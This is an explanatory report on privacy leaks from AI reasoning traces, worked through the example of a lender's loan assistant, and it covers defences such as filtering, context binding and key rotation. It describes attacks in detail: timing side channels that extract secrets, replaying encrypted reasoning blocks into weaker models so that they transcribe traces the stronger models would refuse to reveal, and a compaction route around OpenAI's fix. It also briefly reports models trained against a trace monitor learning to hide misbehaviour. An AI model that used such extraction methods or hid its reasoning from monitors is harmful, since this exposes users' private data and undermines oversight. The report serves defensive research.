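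Qiao and colleagues ran four models with reasoning switched off and then on. With reasoning on, the share of answers that revealed the secret fell from 89.4 to 81.4 per cent, but 82.4 per cent of the traces also revealed it. Of the 4,000 pairs of trace and answer, 2,855 leaked the secret in both places, 440 only in the trace, 402 only in the answer, and 303 in neither. In total, 92.4 per cent of the pairs leaked it in at least one place, compared with 89.4 per cent of answers with reasoning off.

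| Test | Answers that leak, reasoning off | Answers that leak, reasoning on | Leaks in the trace only | Total exposure, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B (Otroshi Shahreza) | 55% | 42% | 22% | 65% |
| Apertus 8B (Otroshi Shahreza) | 69% | 79% | 7% | 87% |
| Average of four models (Qiao and colleagues) | 89.4% | 81.4% | 11.0% | 92.4% |

(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

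The table shows how answers can leak less while total exposure rises. Reasoning gives the model a chance to notice that it shouldn't share something, but the model often writes that information in its trace to consider it. The share of Qwen3 8B's answers that leaked fell by 13 percentage points, but new leaks in the trace raised the total. An evaluation of the answers alone would have shown an improvement. Apertus 8B's answers didn't leak less. Both benchmarks were designed to provoke leaks, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often leaks happen in ordinary use.

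### Answers that reveal a secret without stating it

Reasoning can also make an apparently harmless answer more revealing. Otroshi Shahreza asked the models for facts derived from a protected record, such as the age difference between the user and another person, or whether that person had a mental-health diagnosis. To rule out lucky guesses, he repeated each question with a twin record in which one field was changed so that the correct answer was different. The models got both versions right in at most 26 per cent of pairs without reasoning, but with reasoning Apertus 8B did so in 91 per cent and Qwen3 8B in 75 per cent.

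Even a refusal can reveal private data. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B refused the mental-health question for 75 per cent of the people with a psychiatric diagnosis and 25 per cent of those without one. The model looked up the diagnosis before deciding whether to refuse, so someone who knew this pattern could treat a refusal as evidence of a diagnosis.

A model's earlier reasoning can also leak private data later in a conversation. In another test, Otroshi Shahreza removed the protected record after the first question but left the model's reasoning in its context. When the user then asked what the model had found, Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations. Five of the other six models did so in none or almost none. The lender should therefore not assume that deleting a document from an open conversation removes its contents.

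### Summaries can repeat the secret

If the lender shows its loan officers a reasoning summary, that summary is another text that can leak private data. Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, gave models a secret and a password in each of 500 scenarios. The models were told to reveal the secret only to a user who supplied the password, and never to reveal the password itself. When users simply asked for the secret without supplying the password, Gemini 2.5 Flash withheld both in every answer, but its reasoning summaries often contained the password.

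In one example, a user asks to hear a campfire story but admits forgetting the password. The model politely refuses in its answer, but the summary gives the missing password as the reason and quotes the password itself. Anyone who could read the summary could copy the password into the next message.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, and current summaries may reveal less private data. Still, the lender can't assume that the summarising model is given the confidentiality rules in the assistant's instructions, or that it follows them. The lender can test this in an afternoon, without access to the raw trace, by planting invented secrets in test files and searching the summaries for them.

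### Filtering a trace before anyone sees it

Since instructions work poorly, a company can check the text itself before releasing it. Ahrend and colleagues compared several filters on the output of six models. They put 11 types of invented personal data in the prompt, asked the models to repeat it, and told them to explain their steps. Asking for steps raised average leakage from 52.3 to 86.3 per cent. For the proprietary models, the filters checked the steps requested in the output, which may differ from the hidden trace.

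The simplest filter looks for patterns, such as an "@" for an email address or 12 to 19 digits for a credit card. The second is a small statistical classifier that learned from 2,220 examples which words tend to accompany personal data. The third, GLiNER2, is an entity recogniser, a model that labels names, dates and similar items in a text. The fourth is a judge, a second language model that reads the output and decides whether it leaks private data. The judges tested were o4-mini and Claude Opus.

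They scored the filters in two main ways. Recall is the share of leaked data that a filter catches. The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of a filter's alarms that are correct. Their risk-weighted version averages the F1 scores of the different data types, but counts a credit card or social security number nine times as much as a name or job title, and a phone number or date of birth three times as much:

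F1(risk) = Σ wₖ F1ₖ / Σ wₖ, where the weight wₖ of each type is 1, 3 or 9.

| Filter | Recall | Risk-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Statistical classifier | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Entity recogniser (GLiNER2) | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Judge (o4-mini) | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Judge (Claude Opus) | 0.85 | 0.74 |

On average, the Opus judge caught the most data, but the entity recogniser was better at catching the most dangerous kinds. Results varied widely between models. The Opus judge scored above 0.99 on the output of Llama 3.3 and Mixtral, but only 0.256 on DeepSeek-R1, where the crude pattern rules did best, at 0.637. Ahrend and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning restates personal data in altered forms that the filters don't recognise. That is discouraging, because trace filters have to handle long reasoning.

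During development, the researchers found that a judge could be wordy and repeat parts of its instructions, which risked a second leak, so they restricted it to a fixed output format. Running the judge at another company also exposes the private data to that company.

None of the filters would reliably catch the remark about the applicant's health. The study counted only personal data that reappeared nearly word for word, and "she may be ill" contains no name, number or date. A judge could at least look for such inferences if instructed to, whereas a pattern rule can't. Otroshi Shahreza makes a similar point about one-word answers, which reveal a diagnosis without containing any identifier.

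Who can filter, and when, matters as much as the method. Only the provider can filter a hidden trace. The lender can filter the summary and the answer, but it would have to hold back the text until the check finished, so officers would no longer see it appear word by word. The lender's filter also leaves the encrypted block unchanged, so the original reasoning still goes into the lender's log and may return to the model on the next turn.

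Filtering the trace before the model answers changes what the model can use. Green and colleagues let their models finish reasoning, replaced every private value in the trace with a placeholder, and then had the models answer. The answers became 3.13 points more private on average but 8.13 points less useful. Answers from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B were no more private, because these models took personal data from the prompt rather than from their reasoning.

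### Training models to control their traces

Training can address the cause more directly, by teaching a model to follow instructions while it reasons. In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) did this without privacy examples, arguing that a model that learned to obey any instruction about its reasoning would also obey one about privacy. They had another model rewrite DeepSeek-R1's traces for school maths problems to follow instructions about form, such as reasoning in bullet points or in the voice of Albert Einstein. They then trained six small models, of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on up to 3,000 of these examples.

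The versions that followed instructions best in their traces got worse at following them in their answers. The researchers therefore used a method they call staged decoding, which switches between two adapters (small sets of added weights that can be swapped without changing the rest of the model). One adapter was active while the model wrote its trace, and the other while it wrote its answer.

On the password test by Sam and colleagues, the method raised the overall privacy score of Qwen 3 14B from 41 to 93 per cent, and the score for its traces alone from 12 to 90 per cent. Across the six models, the average gain was about 22 points on this test and 23 on a second one, which used conversations containing private information. But the smallest model's score on the password test fell from 42 to 23 per cent.

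The models also became worse at maths. Qwen 3 14B's accuracy on harder problems fell from 45 to 28 per cent, and the other five lost a similar share of their accuracy or more. On the privacy tests, the loss of usefulness was smaller and less consistent. Puerto and colleagues think a small training set explains part of the damage and that a provider could do better with a full training run. A lender that works with repayment ratios would want evidence of that improvement before using such a model.

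Other researchers have targeted privacy directly. Puerto and colleagues describe work by Das and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned models on traces free of personal data, and by Batra and colleagues (2025), who adjusted a model's internal activations as it reasoned. Qiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to complete tasks without stating sensitive conclusions. This cut leakage from 78.4 to 64.8 per cent and barely affected task completion, but they tested the trained model with reasoning turned off, so they did not measure leakage in its traces.

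Training a model to keep private data out of its trace may also make the trace less useful to a monitor. Puerto and colleagues cite experiments by Baker and colleagues (2025), in which models trained by reinforcement learning against a trace monitor learned to hide misbehaviour instead of stopping it. To avoid this, Puerto and colleagues trained on examples without a monitor, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how much training pressure would make a trace uninformative.

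In the loan case, if the provider trains its model never to mention illness, an auditor who obtains the trace will find no remark about the clinic, even if the clinic payments influenced the recommendation. The applicant would gain some privacy but lose the best evidence for her complaint.

### Reading a secret from the amount of reasoning

Filters and training both deal with the text of the trace, but information can also escape through a side channel, such as length, token counts or timing. In May 2026, Matthew Green described a side-channel test in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*. He put a secret in an application's instructions and told the model never to reveal it. Then, acting as a malicious user, he asked the model to look at one bit of the secret and do an easy calculation if it was 0 or a very long one if it was 1. The visible reply was the same in both cases.

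The model could comply without breaking its instructions, because it mentioned the bit only in its hidden reasoning. But a 1 produced much more reasoning than a 0, so the encrypted block was larger, the reasoning token count was higher, and the reply took longer to arrive. After measuring some short and long responses, Green could sort new ones into zeros and ones.

His demonstration used ten trials for each bit of an eight-bit secret, or 80 in all. At that rate, a ten-character password with eight bits per character would take 800 requests, and a yes-or-no secret would take ten. Suppose the lender opened its assistant to applicants and put a fraud marker in the instructions. An applicant could ask the model to add up a long list of numbers silently if his file had a marker, and to reply "thank you" in either case. He could then time the reply with a stopwatch to find out whether he had been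 marked, without access to the API.

Green recovered secrets he had planted but failed to extract the providers' own hidden instructions, apparently because the models have none when a developer calls them through the API. OpenAI told him that it couldn't reproduce his report. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning for developers to its documentation. That response leaves companies such as the lender, which may never have heard of the problem, responsible for preventing leaks.

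Green points out that no change to the encryption would fix this. His best suggestion is that a model should decide whether a request is acceptable before it reasons about the secret, but he adds that this decision often takes reasoning too. When Qwen3 32B refused, for example, it checked the diagnosis before deciding not to discuss it.

### Guessing the topic from encrypted traffic

Green's attacker takes part in the conversation, whereas an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can only watch the encrypted traffic. That can still be enough to guess what the conversation is about. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides a message's content but not its size, because the encrypted version is only longer than the original by a small constant. Most chat services also stream their replies, sending each word or group of words as soon as the model produces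 it, so an observer sees a long series of message sizes and the intervals between them.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to recognise conversations about money laundering from packet sizes and timing alone. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each one 100 times to 28 models, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 98 per cent on a measure that combines precision and recall.

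A real observer would have to find a few such conversations among many others. McDonald and Bar Or estimated the results if one conversation in 10,000 were a target. For 17 models, including reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, an observer could pick out 5 to 20 per cent of the target conversations without any false alarms. The test used one narrow topic and one collection of background questions, so performance on real traffic could well be lower. But the classifiers improved with more training data, which a government could collect in large amounts.

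An observer already knows that the lender's assistant discusses loans, so learning the topic tells them little, but they might also be able to guess the recommendation. McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that the total length of a response can reveal which category a model has chosen. If refusals come with a longer explanation than approvals, the length of the response could reveal the decision. Hiding the trace doesn't prevent this, and the observer can also measure how long the model pauses to reason.

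A provider can make the traffic harder to read by padding packets with random filler, sending several tokens in each packet, or inserting dummy packets. McDonald and Bar Or tried all three and found that each weakened the attack without stopping it. Several providers have since introduced countermeasures.

Two other papers help explain why leaks persist even when providers group or pad tokens. According to *NetEcho* (2025), an observer can estimate how many tokens a grouped packet contains because models produce tokens at a fairly steady pace. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) examines a common way of speeding up models, in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and keeps the correct guesses. The number of tokens per packet then depends on how predictable the text is. Even with every token padded to the same size, the researchers used this variation to identify prompts with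 more than 50 per cent accuracy.

### What padding and coarser counts would cost

A provider could also pad each encrypted block to the next of a few fixed sizes, such as the equivalent of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. Traces of 1,100 and 1,900 tokens would then produce blocks of the same size. Padding would use more storage and bandwidth but no extra model computation. Blocks above the smallest size would at most double in length.

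Fixed sizes would do little against Green's attack, though, because the attacker chooses the two calculations. If one takes 500 tokens and the other 6,000, their blocks end up in different size classes. Padding every block to the maximum would hide the difference, but a trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so most blocks would become many times larger.

Padding is also pointless if the response reports the exact number of reasoning tokens beside the block. The provider could round that number up to the next thousand, but customers pay by the token, so a customer would be charged for 1,000 tokens when the model wrote 300. The provider could instead charge the exact amount and show only a monthly total, which would hide each request among thousands of others. The lender then couldn't tell which requests were expensive, and it would lose its only way to check the bill, since it can't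 read the reasoning.

A better compromise would be to give the lender exact counts and its users none. The lender needs the counts for its accounting, but it has no reason to pass them or the blocks on to users through its chat window. Withholding both has almost no downside and leaves an outside attacker with only the response time.

Response time is the hardest signal to hide. If a model writes 100 tokens a second, 500 tokens take five seconds and 6,000 take a minute. To make the two look alike, the lender would have to hold every reply for a minute, which few users would tolerate. Random delays would slow replies less, but an attacker can repeat the question and average them out. Capping the length of reasoning narrows the range of response times but makes the model somewhat worse on hard cases. Limiting the number of requests makes long secrets impractical to extract, but neither measure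 would protect a yes-or-no secret for long.

The lender can avoid most of this by keeping the secret out of the model's context. The assistant doesn't need the fraud marker to answer an applicant's questions, and ordinary software can check it separately before the lender pays out. Sam and colleagues similarly recommend that a conventional program check passwords, and that perhaps the model should have no access to the confidential information.

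## Encrypted reasoning blocks: design, failure and repair

An attacker can learn something about a trace by timing replies or counting tokens, without opening the block that contains it. Only the provider has the key to open a block, but in the summer of 2026, researchers recovered the contents of more than 300,000 blocks without stealing a key or finding a flaw in the cipher. They sent the blocks back unaltered, and the providers' own systems decrypted them in conversations where they didn't belong.

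### What the encryption guarantees

Handing the trace to the client saves the provider storage. Panfilov and colleagues add that if every model a company runs can open every block, the reasoning is preserved when a customer switches to a cheaper model mid-conversation or the company re-routes the conversation. This shared access later made the attacks possible.

As of July 2026, no provider had described its encryption in detail, so outsiders inferred the design from how the blocks behave. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Matthew Green noted that a block grows when the model does more reasoning, and that any change to the block's random-looking part produces an error. Green and Panfilov et al. both concluded that the blocks use authenticated encryption, which hides a message and detects changes to it. Its common modern form is authenticated encryption with associated data (AEAD).

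AEAD takes four inputs. They are a secret key K, a nonce N (a number used only once with that key), the message, which here is the reasoning r, and the associated data A. Associated data is information that needs protection from alteration but not from view, such as a version number. The output is a ciphertext C and a short authentication tag T:

Encrypt(K, N, A, r) → (C, T)

Decrypt(K, N, A, C, T) → r, or an error

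If anyone changes a single bit of N, A, C or T, decryption returns the error.

The provider does both the encryption and the decryption, so the client can't read, edit or forge a block. But AEAD doesn't hide the length of the message or stop anyone from copying a block, and a copy decrypts as well as the original. The provider can't tell from the tag who is presenting the block, in which conversation, or how many times it has been presented, unless the associated data includes something to check.

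According to Panfilov and colleagues, the header of an encrypted reasoning block in early 2026 could specify the model, block type, version and key, depending on the provider. They found no sign that providers checked whether a block came from the same user or conversation. A provider could therefore confirm that its own system had written the reasoning, but not that the reasoning belonged to the conversation in which it appeared.

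Anthropic calls its encrypted field "signature", but Green tested the field and found no digital signature in it. Anyone can check a digital signature with the public key, but checking an authentication tag requires the secret key. An auditor who finds a block in the lender's log therefore can't even confirm that it is genuine without the provider's help.

Green also thought that Anthropic's 12-byte nonces were probably a bit too short. Two blocks encrypted with the same key and nonce can reveal information about both traces, and a company that uses one key for all its customers encrypts a very large number of blocks with it. If the nonces are random, the probability that any two of n blocks share one is about n²/2⁹⁷, or six in a million after a trillion blocks. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that the provider check each nonce for uniqueness before it sends the block.

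### Green's replays

Green couldn't alter a block, so he tried replay, which means sending an unaltered block back somewhere other than where it was produced. He sent blocks back out of order, then in other sessions, and then in sessions on a different account. Neither OpenAI's API nor Anthropic's returned an error. OpenAI's also accepted blocks from one model in a request to another, while the Claude models were more restrictive.

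An API could accept a block without the reasoning affecting the model, and most of Green's replays had no visible effect. In one test, however, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number, and Green moved the block containing that reasoning to a new session on another account. The model there produced the same number, although nothing else in the new conversation mentioned it.

Green inferred that each provider probably protects everyone's reasoning with a single global key that it rarely changes. This would matter most to customers with zero data retention, because anyone who stole that key could read the blocks in every customer's logs. The inference is reasonable but not certain, since a provider with a separate key for each account would get the same result if its servers used whichever key the block's header named. Under either design, the servers don't check that the block belongs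 to the caller's account.

Green had less success extracting data that he had told the first model not to reveal, because the model that received the replayed block mostly followed that instruction too. He remained convinced that it could be done and published his results partly so that someone else could look for a way. He also advised the providers to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts, though he couldn't say exactly what harm such reuse would cause. Neither company treated his report as a vulnerability.

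### Reading a strong model's trace through a weaker one

Within weeks, Panfilov and colleagues found a way to recover the text of encrypted reasoning blocks. They tested the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in early July 2026 and published the results in August. All three APIs accepted blocks from other sessions and other users, as well as many blocks that a different model had written. The researchers used this compatibility between models to recover the text reliably.

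Providers train their strongest models to refuse to disclose their reasoning, and add filters to detect attempts to extract it. The cheaper models in the same family have weaker defences. When a cheaper model received a stronger model's encrypted reasoning block, the provider decrypted the trace and put it into the cheaper model's context. The researchers then got the cheaper model to repeat it. The stronger model never received the request, so its training to refuse had no effect.

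The companies differed in how widely their models accepted one another's blocks. Every Gemini model the researchers tested accepted blocks from every other. The Claude models also accepted one another's blocks, except for Fable 5's, which only Fable 5 accepted. At OpenAI, the GPT-5.6 models accepted blocks from one another and from older models, but the older models didn't accept blocks from the GPT-5.6 models. The Fable 5 exception suggests that Anthropic already had some means of restricting a block to one model.

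OpenAI's models were also the hardest to get traces from, because even the weakest suitable one had safeguards that the researchers had to work around for each block. With Anthropic, the same request worked throughout the main test.

Panfilov and colleagues had no original traces to compare with their copies, so they compared lengths. For 120 programming problems per model, they divided the number of tokens they recovered by the number of reasoning tokens the provider billed. They report a median ratio of 1.00 for all three companies, with between 82 and 89 per cent of the copies within 5 per cent of the billed length. The copies were roughly five times as long as the summaries that customers normally see.

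The copies are probably close to the originals. Their lengths matched on problem after problem, even though some traces ran to a few hundred tokens and others to ten thousand, and a model inventing plausible traces would be unlikely to match them so consistently. Matching lengths don't prove that the words match, however, and the researchers concede that they couldn't verify every token. The copies may not be exact enough to settle a dispute over a single sentence.

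Some of the recovered text was material the model had deliberately left out of its answer. In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 gave car makers harmless advice on preventing theft, while its trace described the weaknesses that thieves exploit. Developers avoid training such material out of traces so that the traces stay useful to monitors, and they rely on nobody outside the company reading it.

### What the published logs contained

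The same method worked on other people's blocks. Programmers often publish the logs of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) so that others can reproduce their work. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 logged sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where people share code and data. They decoded 315,320 reasoning blocks and used a language model to flag private information in them.

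The paper reports personal data in 4.9 per cent of the sessions but only 0.3 per cent of the blocks, because the average session contained 47 blocks and one block with personal data is enough to expose a session. The paper's other totals differ mainly because some include benchmark runs, in which a test gives the agent an invented person's details. One benchmark supplies a complete persona with a passport number and a payment card, so counting its runs inflates the total for personal data.

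| Count | What it covers | Benchmark data |
|---|---|---|
| 328 of 6,708 sessions (4.9%) | Sessions that leaked at least one "real sensitive item" | In the 6,708; the word "real" may exclude invented personas from the 328 |
| 1,028 of 315,320 blocks (0.3%) | Blocks with at least one privacy leak | Included in the 315,320 |
| 912 | Distinct private items from all sources | Included |
| 704 | Distinct private items from genuine user sessions | Excluded |
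| 64 of the 704 | Items that appear nowhere in the visible conversation | Excluded |
| 367 and 182 | Items of personal data and credentials, as given in the abstract | Apparently included |

The last two figures add up to 549, which matches neither 704 nor 912. The paper sorts the 912 items into three categories, so the abstract may leave out one of them.

The 704 items from genuine sessions are the best measure of actual harm. They include 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys, any of which might give a stranger access to someone's systems. They also include 130 names, 36 postal addresses and 30 personal email addresses.

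The 64 items missing from the visible conversation are especially troubling, because the person who published the log couldn't have found them by reading it. Panfilov and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have drawn on its memory of earlier conversations, or the user may have removed an item from the visible text before publishing but had no way to remove it from the block.

Asking an agent to remove secrets from its work could itself cause a leak, because the model often reread the session history and listed the secrets in its reasoning. One agent, asked to prepare a code repository for publication, wrote out the keys it was supposed to delete. If a loan officer asks the assistant to redact the clinic's name, the model may well write that name into a new trace.

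These percentages describe people who publish agent logs, most of whom are probably programmers, and the language model that flagged the leaks will have made some mistakes. The researchers expect private logs to be worse because they contain more sensitive work, but they didn't measure this. It is very likely true for the lender, since almost every file it sends is full of personal data and most of its blocks probably contain some. The whole study, including the controlled tests, cost about $30,000 in API credits, which a criminal group could afford.

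### The first fixes and the compaction gap

Panfilov and colleagues reported the attacks to the providers before publishing. This time all the providers acknowledged the report, and by August the attacks no longer worked. Panfilov and colleagues describe the main remedy as adding session information to the block, so that it passes verification only in its original conversation and with the model that produced it.

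OpenAI's first fix seems to have been narrower. Becker (2026), in *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling*, writes that it only stopped customers from replaying a block into a different model. Researchers at Xint, the security company where Becker works, found a way around the fix in the same month OpenAI introduced it.

The gap was in compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter version so that the model can continue it. At OpenAI, a model writes the shorter version, and to do so it has to read the conversation, including the old reasoning. Compaction ran on the same model that had produced the trace, so it passed OpenAI's new check. The API then returned the shorter version as a separate encrypted item, which other models would still accept. Xint's researchers got the reasoning copied into this item and had other models repeat it.

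OpenAI had restricted the reasoning block but not the other encrypted item that could contain the same text. Any feature that reads a trace and produces portable output needs the same restriction as the trace, and such features are easy to overlook. OpenAI paid the researchers $6,000 and deployed a fix on 23 October 2026, about two months after they found the problem. It hasn't disclosed what the fix was.

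### Binding a block to its place

Panfilov and colleagues describe a design for context binding, which ties each block to its user, session and position. The provider first puts the user's identifier in the block's associated data. When a block arrives, the provider compares that identifier with the account that sent the request and rejects the block if they differ. This check takes almost no computation and no storage, and it would have made the blocks in the published logs useless to other users.

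If the user identifier stands for the lender's whole account, a block from one applicant's file would still work in another's. If it stands for the individual loan officer, the reasoning is lost when a colleague takes over the case. Each block therefore has to be bound to the conversation as well as the user.

The paper's second step is a hash chain. A hash function H turns text of any length into a short value, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find another text with the same value or work back to the original. The paper uses one symbol, τ, for both the reasoning in a block and the hash that protects it. It is clearer to write rₙ for the reasoning in block n and cₙ for the context hash in that block's associated data. Following the paper's explanation in words, the formula is then:

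cₙ₊₁ = H(user_id ‖ session_id ‖ H(rₙ ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁)

The sign ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The salts are extra values mixed into the hashes. Associated data is not encrypted, so without a salt, anyone with a log could guess the text of a short trace, hash the guess and compare the result with the hash in the log. The provider can prevent this by keeping the salts secret.

Suppose the loan officer asks three questions about one application. The first block has no predecessor, so a fixed starting value can take the place of the earlier reasoning.

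| Turn | Question | Reasoning | Context hash in the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Should we approve this loan? | r₁, with the remark about the clinic | c₁ = H(user_id ‖ session_id ‖ H(start ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁) |
| 2 | What about a smaller loan? | r₂ | c₂ = H(user_id ‖ session_id ‖ H(r₁ ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁) |
| 3 | What about a longer term? | r₃ | c₃ = H(user_id ‖ session_id ‖ H(r₂ ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁) |

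When the officer asks a fourth question, the lender's software sends all three blocks back. The provider calculates c₁, compares it with the hash in block 1 and decrypts r₁. It needs r₁ to calculate c₂, and then r₂ to calculate c₃. If someone has swapped blocks 1 and 2, or inserted a block from another applicant's file, the hashes don't match and the provider rejects the request. In a stateless API, the client may have to supply the session identifier, which a thief with the log could also do. The user identifier, however, comes from the login, which the thief doesn't have.

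#### A fork

Suppose the officer also wants to see what would happen with a guarantor. She goes back to the end of the second turn and asks a different third question, which creates a second branch with its own reasoning, r₃′. Both branches share blocks 1 and 2, so the provider can verify either branch from the start, and the officer doesn't have to repeat the first two questions.

Blocks 3 and 3′ have the same context hash because they share a user, session and predecessor. The provider would accept either one after block 2, so at this point the chain can't prevent someone from swapping them. The branches separate one turn later, when the fourth block in one branch depends on r₃ and the fourth block in the other depends on r₃′. A provider could separate them immediately by adding the officer's question to the hash.

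#### A compaction

After the third turn, the software compacts the conversation. It replaces the first two turns with a short summary and drops blocks 1 and 2. Block 3 is still legitimate, but the provider needs r₂ to calculate c₃, and the client no longer sends r₂. If the provider relied only on the chain, it would have to reject block 3.

Panfilov and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree, a structure in which hashes are themselves hashed in pairs until only one, the root, remains. Write eₙ for the hash of the whole of block n. For the three blocks on the officer's original branch, the provider calculates:

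p = H(e₁ ‖ e₂)

root = H(p ‖ e₃)

The provider keeps p and the root, so the blocks can be discarded. When block 3 arrives alone, the provider hashes it, combines the hash with p and checks that the result matches the stored root. A match shows that block 3 came third in this session, after two blocks that have since been discarded. The provider can still decrypt block 3 because c₃ is sent with it.

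This preserves the order of the surviving blocks, but the record may be incomplete. The provider can tell that something came before block 3, but not what it was. The paper's design allows this because guaranteeing that nobody had removed anything would mean recalculating every later hash after each compaction. The tree also makes the API slightly less stateless, since the provider has to store a few dozen bytes for each session.

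The summary that replaces the first two turns also needs protection. It may repeat the remark about the clinic, and Xint's researchers extracted reasoning through this kind of replacement text. A Merkle tree over the old blocks would not have stopped them. The provider has to bind the summary to the same user and session, and keep models with weaker defences from opening it.

#### What the chain leaves open

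A customer can still replay a whole conversation in the right order and then ask the model to reveal the reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues admit this but argue that an attacker would need the full session, where a single captured block used to be enough. The change helps the applicant a lot, because a stranger who finds the lender's log can't pass the user check, but it does much less to protect the provider's methods, since the customer who wants to copy them owns the account.

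Read literally, the formula also covers only the reasoning, not the visible messages, so someone could keep the blocks in order and rewrite the questions around them. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers suggest hashing the exact prompt and the preceding conversation too. Since GPT-6.2, OpenAI has dropped the reasoning that follows an edited message, which has a similar effect.

The researchers propose that a provider should never accept the same block twice, even within a session, which seems hard to reconcile with the other properties they want. A stateless client resends every earlier block on each turn, and both branches of a fork need the blocks they share. Software also repeats requests when the network fails. The rule could work if the provider stored the conversation, but then it would have little need to send out blocks.

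### Blocks that already exist

Context binding can't protect blocks issued before providers introduced it. The 6,708 sessions are still public, other people may have downloaded them, and their blocks contain nothing that identifies a user or a conversation. According to Panfilov and colleagues, the only retroactive remedy is key rotation, in which the provider starts using a new key and refuses to decrypt any block that depends on the old one.

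Rotation is simple and thorough, but it stops legitimate customers from resuming old sessions. A lender that paused an application while the applicant looked for a missing payslip would lose the reasoning done so far. The researchers therefore suggest a limited period in which the provider accepts both formats, and a service that reissues old blocks under the new scheme once the customer proves that the session was theirs.

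That proof may be difficult because the old blocks don't record who created them. The provider would have to consult its own records, and it has none for customers with zero data retention. An attacker can also use the transition period. A short one seems better, since most customers would only have to repeat some reasoning, while a longer one could expose a working password.

Rotating the encryption keys does not protect text that someone has already decoded. Panfilov and colleagues advise anyone who shared a log with its reasoning blocks to treat everything the model reasoned about as exposed. In practice, this means changing the passwords and keys the agent had access to, including those that never appeared in the visible conversation, and removing the blocks from any log before publishing it.

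### Keeping the trace on the server, or nowhere

A provider could avoid much of this by storing the trace on its own servers and sending the client only a random identifier, as OpenAI already does for customers who let it store their responses. A published log would then contain the identifier instead of the trace. Panfilov and colleagues consider this a robust remedy, but say it increases storage costs and makes the API considerably more complex.

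Storage space is probably the smaller problem with keeping traces on the provider's servers. A trace of 10,000 tokens takes up roughly 40 kilobytes, so a million of them would fit on a laptop. It is harder to find the right trace quickly from whichever server handles the next request, and to delete it on time. A database of every customer's reasoning would also attract thieves, and customers with zero data retention have asked the provider not to store their data. The provider must still check that each identifier belongs to the caller, or it will repeat the original mistake of letting one customer use another's trace.

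The most drastic alternative is to delete the reasoning after each turn. The provider neither stores the trace nor returns it, so there is no block to replay. Several providers support this, and recent versions of Qwen, an open-weight model family, have a setting for it.

The drawback is that the model has to repeat earlier reasoning. When the loan officer asks about a smaller loan, the model's context contains its earlier recommendation and any reasons it gave, but not the list of debts behind the 46 per cent unless the answer included it. The model may need more tokens to recalculate the figure, and it may count the debts differently the second time. The remark about the clinic would also be gone, so an auditor could no longer find it.

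Deletion also has to wait until the turn is over. If the model pauses mid-reasoning to request a credit report, the unfinished trace must be stored while the lender's software fetches the report. Either the provider holds the trace for those few seconds or the client receives it in an encrypted block.

### Requests that the model obeys

Encryption cannot fully hide reasoning that is kept for later turns. The model has to read the earlier trace to continue from it, and the trace is ordinary text in the model's context. Anyone who can talk to the model can therefore ask about the trace, and the model may reveal it. For this reason, Panfilov and colleagues call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden" and warn users never to treat a block as confidential storage.

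Their own attack worked this way, and so did the extraction campaign that began in July 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* states that the operators manipulated the model's side of the conversation, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database. Context binding limits who can try this with a given block, ideally to the user whose conversation it came from, but it doesn't stop that user.

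The remaining defences have to work on the model and its output. Panfilov and colleagues recommend training every model in a family, including the cheap ones, to refuse requests to transcribe reasoning. They also suggest watching for accounts that submit the same block in many sessions or cause unusual numbers of decryption errors, and revoking misused blocks.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes a similar combination of training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the company now also scans the text a model sends to outside tools, in case the model has copied its reasoning there. A filter that checked only the final answer would miss such a copy.

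O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier turns succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. The tests don't show how much of the drop came from training the model and how much from changes to the API. They also cover only the attacks that OpenAI's testers thought of, and three months earlier Xint's researchers had found one that OpenAI missed.

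An attacker can also improve on a 0.2 per cent success rate by trying repeatedly. If attempts were independent, 500 of them would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Against the older model, two attempts would have had a 79 per cent chance. Someone who wants a single trace might be willing to make 500 attempts, but collecting a million traces would take about 500 million, and the provider would have a good chance of noticing long before that.

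## Copying a model from its reasoning

Anyone who collects thousands of reasoning traces probably wants to train another model on them, a practice called distillation. A developer sends many questions to one model (the teacher), saves its replies, and trains a second model (the student) to reproduce them.

Distillation is an ordinary technique, and much of it is authorised. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions, and OpenAI offers distillation tools to business customers. The dispute is about adversarial distillation, which OpenAI defines as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train or improve another.

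Providers object because a competitor gets the results of their research for the price of some API accounts. They also object on safety grounds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in an issue brief that a student can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. For example, the teacher may be good at finding software flaws but refuse to attack a hospital's network, and the student may learn the skill without the refusal.

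### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

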